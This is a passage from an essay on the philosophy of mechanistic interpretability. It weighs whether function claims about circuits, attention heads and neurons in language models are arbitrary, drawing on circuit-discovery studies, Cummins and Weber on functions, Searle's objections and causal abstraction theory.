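$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement, accounting for 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour lies mainly in early layers and is widely distributed. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it lies mainly in late layers and involves few components. Mahale proposes that a statement should be filed only if a large majority of reasonable settings lead to it, and even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%.

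The 73.2% reflects more than underdetermination, because the metric, the corrupted prompt and the ablation method can each change the capacity under study. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. Even the 59.4% combines analyses of different contrasts. But this doesn't help a regulator much, because the phrase "general logic" doesn't specify which contrast to explain. Two providers could therefore file conflicting documents without either having made a mistake.

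Much of the disagreement also comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Every circuit with at least 5,000 connections led to the statement about early layers, while the smallest seem mostly to have led to the statement about late layers. A small circuit may keep only the heads that write the answer, and a large one may add the earlier parts that supply them with information. The two most common statements could therefore describe different amounts of the same computation. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers dominate.

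Mahale drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the circuits and ran them through the same program. With size held fixed and left out of the statements, the random sets disagreed 38.2% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the real circuits. The searches therefore find something about the model, but not enough to make the statements dependable. When all sizes were taken together, the random sets disagreed 67.7% of the time, less often than the real circuits, but this comparison is misleading because any large random set touches every component in the model and leads to the same statement.

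These results come from one small model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether larger models would give more disagreement or less. The mixture of settings is also uneven, because most circuits failed the threshold under three of the four metrics, and just over half of all the circuits that passed came from the fourth.

### Seventy-five circuits that copy a sequence

Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by keeping the method fixed and varying only the words. In their task, a model sees a series of unrelated words, A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common. They ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used words from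 four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, and ran each search three times with new prompts, producing 75 circuits.

Word frequency accounts for little of the difference between the circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that appeared for only one band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured how much the accuracy rose. Let $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ be the gain on words from that band and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the average gain on the other conditions. The ratio

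$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

would be close to 0 if the added connections did something special for their own band, and 1 if they helped equally everywhere. It was between 0.81 and 0.97 in the five models. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They also copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into a second prompt. Each of the four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts drew on the same frequency band.

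This seems to be because every circuit contains the same mechanism: previous token heads and induction heads work together to copy the sequence. These heads mostly belong to the shared core. Many of the unstable connections involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention thinly. An analyst who listed connections would therefore report 75 different circuits, while one who described what the main heads do would give much the same analysis every time. Function claims in Cummins's sense describe what parts do, so they may be more stable than lists of connections suggest.

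To check that these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

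The circuits for copying weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones, apparently because these circuits were smaller. A replication on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits transferred well, but it didn't find this asymmetry. The tests looked at connections between whole components, so they could have missed specialisation at particular positions in the text or among the features inside a component.

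### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale knew of this work and recognised it as the strongest objection to the finding about conflicting statements. If every search picks one of many equivalent circuits, the conflicts say more about which circuit turned up than about how the model works. Mahale's reply is that the IOI circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two studies differ both in what they varied and in what they mean by "interchangeable":

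| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Picking a name, in GPT-2 Small | Copying a sequence, in five Pythia models |
| What varied | Search objective, metric, contrast, ablation, size and prompts | Word frequency and the sample of prompts |
| Shared connections | 4% for the median pair | 37–79% on average |
| Main test | Do two circuits get the same prompts right? | Do circuits and internal states work on other words? |

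Mahale found that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the prompts. Some agreement of this kind is bound to occur by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time but make unrelated mistakes will agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the prompts. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

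$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits, so knowing which prompts one circuit gets right barely helps predict which prompts another gets right.

In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Circuits that are usually right will usually agree, so this figure is less impressive than it looks, and these circuits may also make largely unrelated mistakes. But the researchers' case rests instead on circuits and internal states continuing to work when moved from one kind of input to another, and Mahale's kappa doesn't test that.

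A low kappa doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms either. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits chose between the two names barely better than chance, and circuits that choose almost at random will not agree beyond chance. The accurate ones also had a low kappa, but a circuit that leaves out many minor contributions may get some near ties between the names wrong, and which ones may depend on the contributions it lacks. Two circuits could then follow the same procedure and fail on different sentences.

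The results are therefore easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Analysts who keep the capacity and method fixed seem to find different connections around a common mechanism, at least for a simple task like copying. Analysts who change the metric, the contrast and the ablation find circuits with little in common, and some of those circuits barely do the task. Nobody has yet applied both sets of tests to the same circuits. A good start would be to take Mahale's accurate circuits, hold constant everything that could change the capacity, and check whether the heads that remain in them have the same roles.

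### Scar, Simba and disjoint groups of neurons

The same question arises for small groups of neurons. In a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The 18 neurons clearly matter, but these results don't show whether removing only 10 of them, or some other set of 18, would have had the same effect.

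In a separate experiment from the one on near-constant neurons, Yavuz studied this in smaller models and with other neurons, because the original model was too large for the available hardware. Yavuz gave the models two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to work out that the main character is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they have when the model is asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

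This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" for the *Lion King* question) for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried every subset of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

Often, two subsets of the group with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer on their own. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions whose answer the whole group could change in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Two analysts could therefore report entirely different groups of neurons for the same answer, each supported by a successful experiment.

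These groups need not be rival mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, though together they do somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects. Let $e_i$ be the amount by which overwriting neuron $i$ reduces the model's margin for "Scar" over "Simba", and $m_0$ the original margin. If the effects added exactly, a subset $S$ would flip the answer whenever

$$\sum_{i\in S}e_i>m_0.$$

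Suppose each of the 12 neurons has an effect of 0.5. Any five neurons are enough to exceed a margin of 2, so two separate groups of five can each do it. Exceeding a margin of 4 takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Across the three models, separate groups existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact contrast deserves some caution.

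Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on which capacity analysts want to explain. Several groups may each seem to explain why the model says "Scar" rather than "Simba". But each group contributes a different part of the margin between the two answers, so an adequate analysis of the margin's size would include them all.

It is also unclear what these neurons contribute. Overwriting them with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz identified the separate groups from the margins and didn't check that each one changes the text the model writes. Shone and Dunlap reach a compatible conclusion about facts in general. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly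 represent related concepts.

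## Does dependence on a chosen capacity make function claims arbitrary?

Researchers who choose different capacities can ascribe different functions to the same component, and each can have good experiments to point to. A sceptic might conclude that function claims about networks are arbitrary, because researchers decide what a component's function is when they decide what to explain. In full, the argument runs:

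1. A component has a function only relative to a target capacity.
2. Researchers may choose any capacity that the network has.
3. No fact about the network makes one choice correct.
4. Researchers therefore decide which functions a component has.
5. A claim is arbitrary if the people who make it decide whether it is true.
6. Function claims about networks are therefore arbitrary.

Cummins's definition makes functions relative to a capacity (1). People who think selection or training determines a part's function will reject this claim, but Weber offers some independent support for it. Biologists sometimes agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether something has a function, which makes sense if they have different capacities in mind.

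Researchers can choose which capacity to explain (2), but only from those the network has. They can't explain how GPT-2 Small proves theorems, because it doesn't prove any. They also need an adequate analysis of the capacity they choose, and the network may not work in the way they propose.

The claim that no fact about the network makes one choice correct (3) is harder to dispute. The training objective, the developers' purpose and the way people use a model could each set the capacity, but they can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) do argue, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that an explanation can be right or wrong whatever researchers want. In their view, a network contains its own explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent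 that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so producing the same outputs isn't enough. But they define this faithfulness over a distribution of inputs, and someone has to choose the distribution.

Even if we grant all this, it doesn't follow that researchers decide which functions a component has (4). They choose the capacity, but whether and how a component contributes to it depends on the network. Similarly, travellers choose whether to walk or drive to a railway station, but they don't decide how long the walk takes.

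### Searle's noisy hearts

The philosopher John Searle gave a biological version of the argument in 1995. He held that people can discover functions only after they have assigned value to something, such as survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and "the noisier heart would be the better heart". If we valued death above all, the function of cancer would be to hasten it. Searle concluded that without these values, there are only causes to discover.

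Weber replies that Searle confuses whether a function claim is true with whether it is worth knowing. A function claim that doesn't specify a goal state is incomplete, just like "the function of X is to regulate blood glucose level", which leaves X unspecified. Once the goal state is specified, the claim is true if that state exists and depends in the right way on what the part does. These conditions don't involve anyone's values. Survival would depend on the heart's pumping even if no one cared about survival, though biologists might then not bother to find this out.

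A system's capacity can depend on what its parts do in several ways. Pumping causes blood to flow, but Weber thinks it is odd to say that pumping causes the circulatory system's ability to transport oxygen, since the pumping and the ability exist at the same time. Pumping is better described as part of what the ability consists in. Likewise, a name mover's copying is part of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name, not an earlier event that gave the model this ability. People who doubt that functions are objective usually accept that causes are, and Weber thinks they have no good reason to deny that these other relations are objective too.

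Searle also thought that talk of functions adds only an evaluation to talk of causes, so science could do without it. Weber compares "function" with "cause". Saying that Billy caused a window to shatter adds nothing to saying that he shattered it, but the word "cause" is still useful for describing what many cases have in common. In any single case, one could drop the word "function" and describe what L9H9 copies and how this helps the model. The dispute about arbitrariness would remain, because someone would still have to choose what to describe.

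Searle's remark about the *better* heart is harder to answer. Weber's conditions don't rank hearts, and he doesn't think biological functions set any standard, except that a part may fail to exercise a capacity it has. Someone who says a component works badly may therefore still be relying on a view about how the model ought to behave, unlike a researcher who says only that a head copies names.

### Choosing the capacity after seeing the results

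A sceptic can accept that function claims are objectively true or false and still object that researchers' interests determine which of the many true claims they report. One researcher might report only that L10H7 lowers the correct name's score in sentences about John and Mary, and another only that it improves predictions of web text. Both would be correct, but either report alone would give a misleading idea of the head. Weber would treat this as a question of scientific significance, not of truth. But disagreements are often about significance, for instance when people want to know whether a component matters to a model's safety.

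A more serious problem is that researchers can pick the capacity after they have seen the results. Suppose they test a component on $k$ tasks to which it makes no difference on average, and that on each task there is a probability $\alpha$ that their sample of prompts will happen to suggest an effect. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one apparent effect is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

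If researchers test a component on 20 independent tasks at $\alpha=0.05$ and it affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If they then report only the task that gave a positive result, as though they had meant to study it all along, their claim will name a precise capacity but have little evidence behind it. Testing on new prompts would probably expose the mistake. It wouldn't rule out claims based on real but trivial effects, because almost every component has a real effect on something.

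Researchers often make discoveries by examining a component first and choosing which capacity to explain afterwards. McDougall and colleagues did this with attention head L10H7, but they then tested their description on the head's weights and on other text.

### A function claim with its terms filled in

Researchers can make selective reporting easier to notice by stating everything on which a claim depends. For L9H9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the statement might look like this:

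| Item | For L9H9 |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small |
| Inputs | Sentences from the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues wrote, with random names |
| Contrast | Sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names |
| Metric | Logit of the recipient's name minus logit of the giver's name |
| Intervention | Replace what the head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on the contrasting sentence |
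| Operation | Copy the name to which the head attends |

The claim is that, on these inputs, L9H9 helps the model favour the recipient over the giver by copying the name it attends to. In Weber's terms, the inputs, the contrast and the metric together specify the goal state. Cummins would also ask for the analysis that the copying is part of, which here is the three-step procedure for picking the name.

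Everything in the table except the operation serves to define a number. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs, $\tilde x$ the sentence that contrasts with input $x$, and $m(x)$ the model's score on $x$. If $m_{c\leftarrow\tilde x}(x)$ is the score after the intervention on component $c$, the component's average effect is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[m(x)-m_{c\leftarrow\tilde x}(x)\big].$$

Researchers choose the distribution, the contrast, the metric and the intervention, but not the resulting value of $\Delta$. The operation they attribute to the component is a hypothesis about how it produces that effect, and the hypothesis can be false even when $\Delta$ is large.

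Many apparent conflicts disappear when researchers write claims out like this. Calling L10H7 a negative name mover doesn't contradict calling it a copy-suppression head, because the two claims use different inputs and metrics. The intervention also matters. If researchers replaced everything L9H9 writes, and not just what it sends directly to the logits, backup heads would make $\Delta$ smaller.

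The drawback is that a claim like this doesn't extend to sentences outside the templates, let alone to other models. Researchers who want to make a more general claim have to specify broader inputs, which makes the claim more useful but also more likely to be wrong.

### What is a neuron's "one main job" relative to?

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He gives the 90% estimate without specifying a target capacity.

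A neuron's "job" could be to respond to certain inputs, to add something to the output, or to supply something that other parts of the network use. The number of jobs a neuron has can depend on which definition is used. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic. An automatic tool assigned it unrelated jobs, but inspection showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

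Shone and Dunlap look at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron might still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. Tigges and colleagues instead group the circuits that include a neuron into "modes". They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. They acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to stand for one thing can depend on what counts as a single concept.

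The number of jobs also depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose 70% of a neuron's effect comes in text about the Titanic, 20% in text about other voyages and 10% in text about steam engines. The neuron has one job if these count as one subject and three if they are counted separately, in which case whether the Titanic is the "main" job depends on how large a share that requires. Cammarata notes that the number also varies with how weak an activation one counts and how deep in the network the neuron is. He doesn't think a single score is very important. He cares more about why several things share a neuron, and thinks that neurons usually start with one use and acquire related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

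The most natural target capacity for the estimate is predicting text in general. Relative to that capacity, a neuron has one main job if most of its contribution to the model's predictions is of one kind. This can be tested once someone chooses a collection of text, a metric and a rule for grouping contributions. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

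A neuron with one job in this sense can still have several functions in Cummins's sense. For example, a neuron might always do the same thing, which is to raise the probability of the word "boat". This may help the model tell the story of the Titanic but hinder it from answering a question about trains. Cammarata's estimate is therefore better understood as a count of operations than of functions.

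### From causal relevance to causal role

A large $\Delta$ shows that a component matters to a capacity but not what the component does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They advise researchers who want to establish a role to state the operation they think the component performs and derive predictions from it. The predictions should cover where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. For instance, if L9H9 copies whichever name it attends to, making it attend to "John" should raise the logit of "John".

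Hu and colleagues use a 2016 experiment on mice to illustrate the next step, from the roles of separate parts to how those parts are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, it hadn't returned by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. If the experimenters had silenced only one side, it would have been unclear where the recovery came from.

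They also want researchers to specify precisely what they are explaining, and to treat the choice between neurons, heads and circuits as a hypothesis. These requirements don't determine which capacity to study, but they make it much harder to ascribe whatever operation one likes to a part of the network.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar dispute about algorithms. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if we may match a system's physical states to a program's states however we like, almost any system counts as running almost any program. Many interpretability researchers rule out such cases by requiring the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed this theory in *Causal Abstraction* partly to help researchers avoid just-so stories unrelated to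 a model's internal workings.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition in a general form. Let $\mathcal L$ be the network and $\mathcal H$ the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ do the same for interventions. Then for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

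$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks each pair and compares the two verdicts. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". A researcher takes the part of the network that supposedly holds the second verdict and replaces its value with the one it has for an input whose second pair matches. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "yes". In one trained network, researchers found no groups of neurons that passed such tests, but they succeeded after rotating the axes along which they described a layer's activations.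 Whether the network implements the algorithm therefore depends on which mappings between the algorithm and the network one allows.

If any translation between a network and an algorithm is allowed, the question of whether the network implements the algorithm becomes trivial. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. Using flexible non-linear translations, Sutter and colleagues even matched an algorithm for the IOI task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The match was perfect on their test interventions, presumably because the translation supplied what the model lacked. With linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only after full training. But requiring linear translations assumes that networks store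 information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend on the interests of the people who use them, but they don't conclude that implementation is arbitrary. They point out that even a contrived translation gives researchers a way to control the network, which is one thing people want from an explanation. But it may not help predict new cases. Suppose a child does the matching task with shapes and faces. If she uses the simple algorithm, she should also manage with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation that has little to do with how she thinks gives no reason to expect this. An interest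 in predicting unfamiliar behaviour therefore rules out many translations.

Linear translations can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let $\mathbf u$ be this neuron's direction, with the value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let $\mathbf v$ be a direction at right angles to it that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Both have length 1. A researcher now patches along the direction halfway between them, $\mathbf p=(\mathbf u+\mathbf v)/\sqrt2$, from a sentence about a woman into the same sentence about a man. If the two activations differ only by $2\mathbf u$, the patch adds

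$$(2\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf p)\,\mathbf p=\mathbf u+\mathbf v.$$

The activation has moved one unit along $\mathbf v$, which may be enough to change "is" to "are". The model then seems to use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, although it doesn't.

The same thing can happen with a feature researchers have good reason to look for. Sutter and colleagues used translations slightly more flexible than rotations and found an apparent "carry the one" feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Overwriting it changed the tens digit of a sum much as a real carry would. But the direction that distinguished sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have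 compensated, but the model probably doesn't use this feature to add.

### What would reduce the arbitrariness?

If researchers fix the capacity in advance, they can't choose a convenient one after seeing the results. The MIB benchmark does part of this by giving everyone the same tasks, corrupted prompts and metric, but entrants to its circuit-finding competition only have to find the important connections, not say what each component does. Researchers running a single study could go further by publishing their whole function claim, including the operation they attribute to each component, before the experiments begin.

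Another safeguard is to check whether a component's description holds across several capacities. Researchers have done this for L10H7, which suppresses copying in web text, IOI sentences and repeated random tokens. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then tried them on several practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results suggest that such descriptions are useful for more than one purpose, but the study didn't test whether a single neuron keeps the same role across tasks. Even if a component's description didn't hold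 across capacities, that wouldn't refute a function claim, since the component may do different things in different settings.

Prediction is a harder test, because it can fail however carefully researchers chose the capacity. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are mostly about what triggers a neuron. In a test closer to its function, Tigges and colleagues simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

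Testing a function claim on new inputs is not enough, however. The false carry feature still worked on sums that Sutter and colleagues had not used to find it, and failed only when they removed it, which was a different kind of intervention. Quirke's clock-time head likewise passed two kinds of intervention before failing a third. A good function claim should therefore predict the results of interventions unlike the ones that suggested it. Researchers have tested this in a few cases, for example by reversing the position signals in the IOI circuit to see whether the name movers would copy the wrong name.
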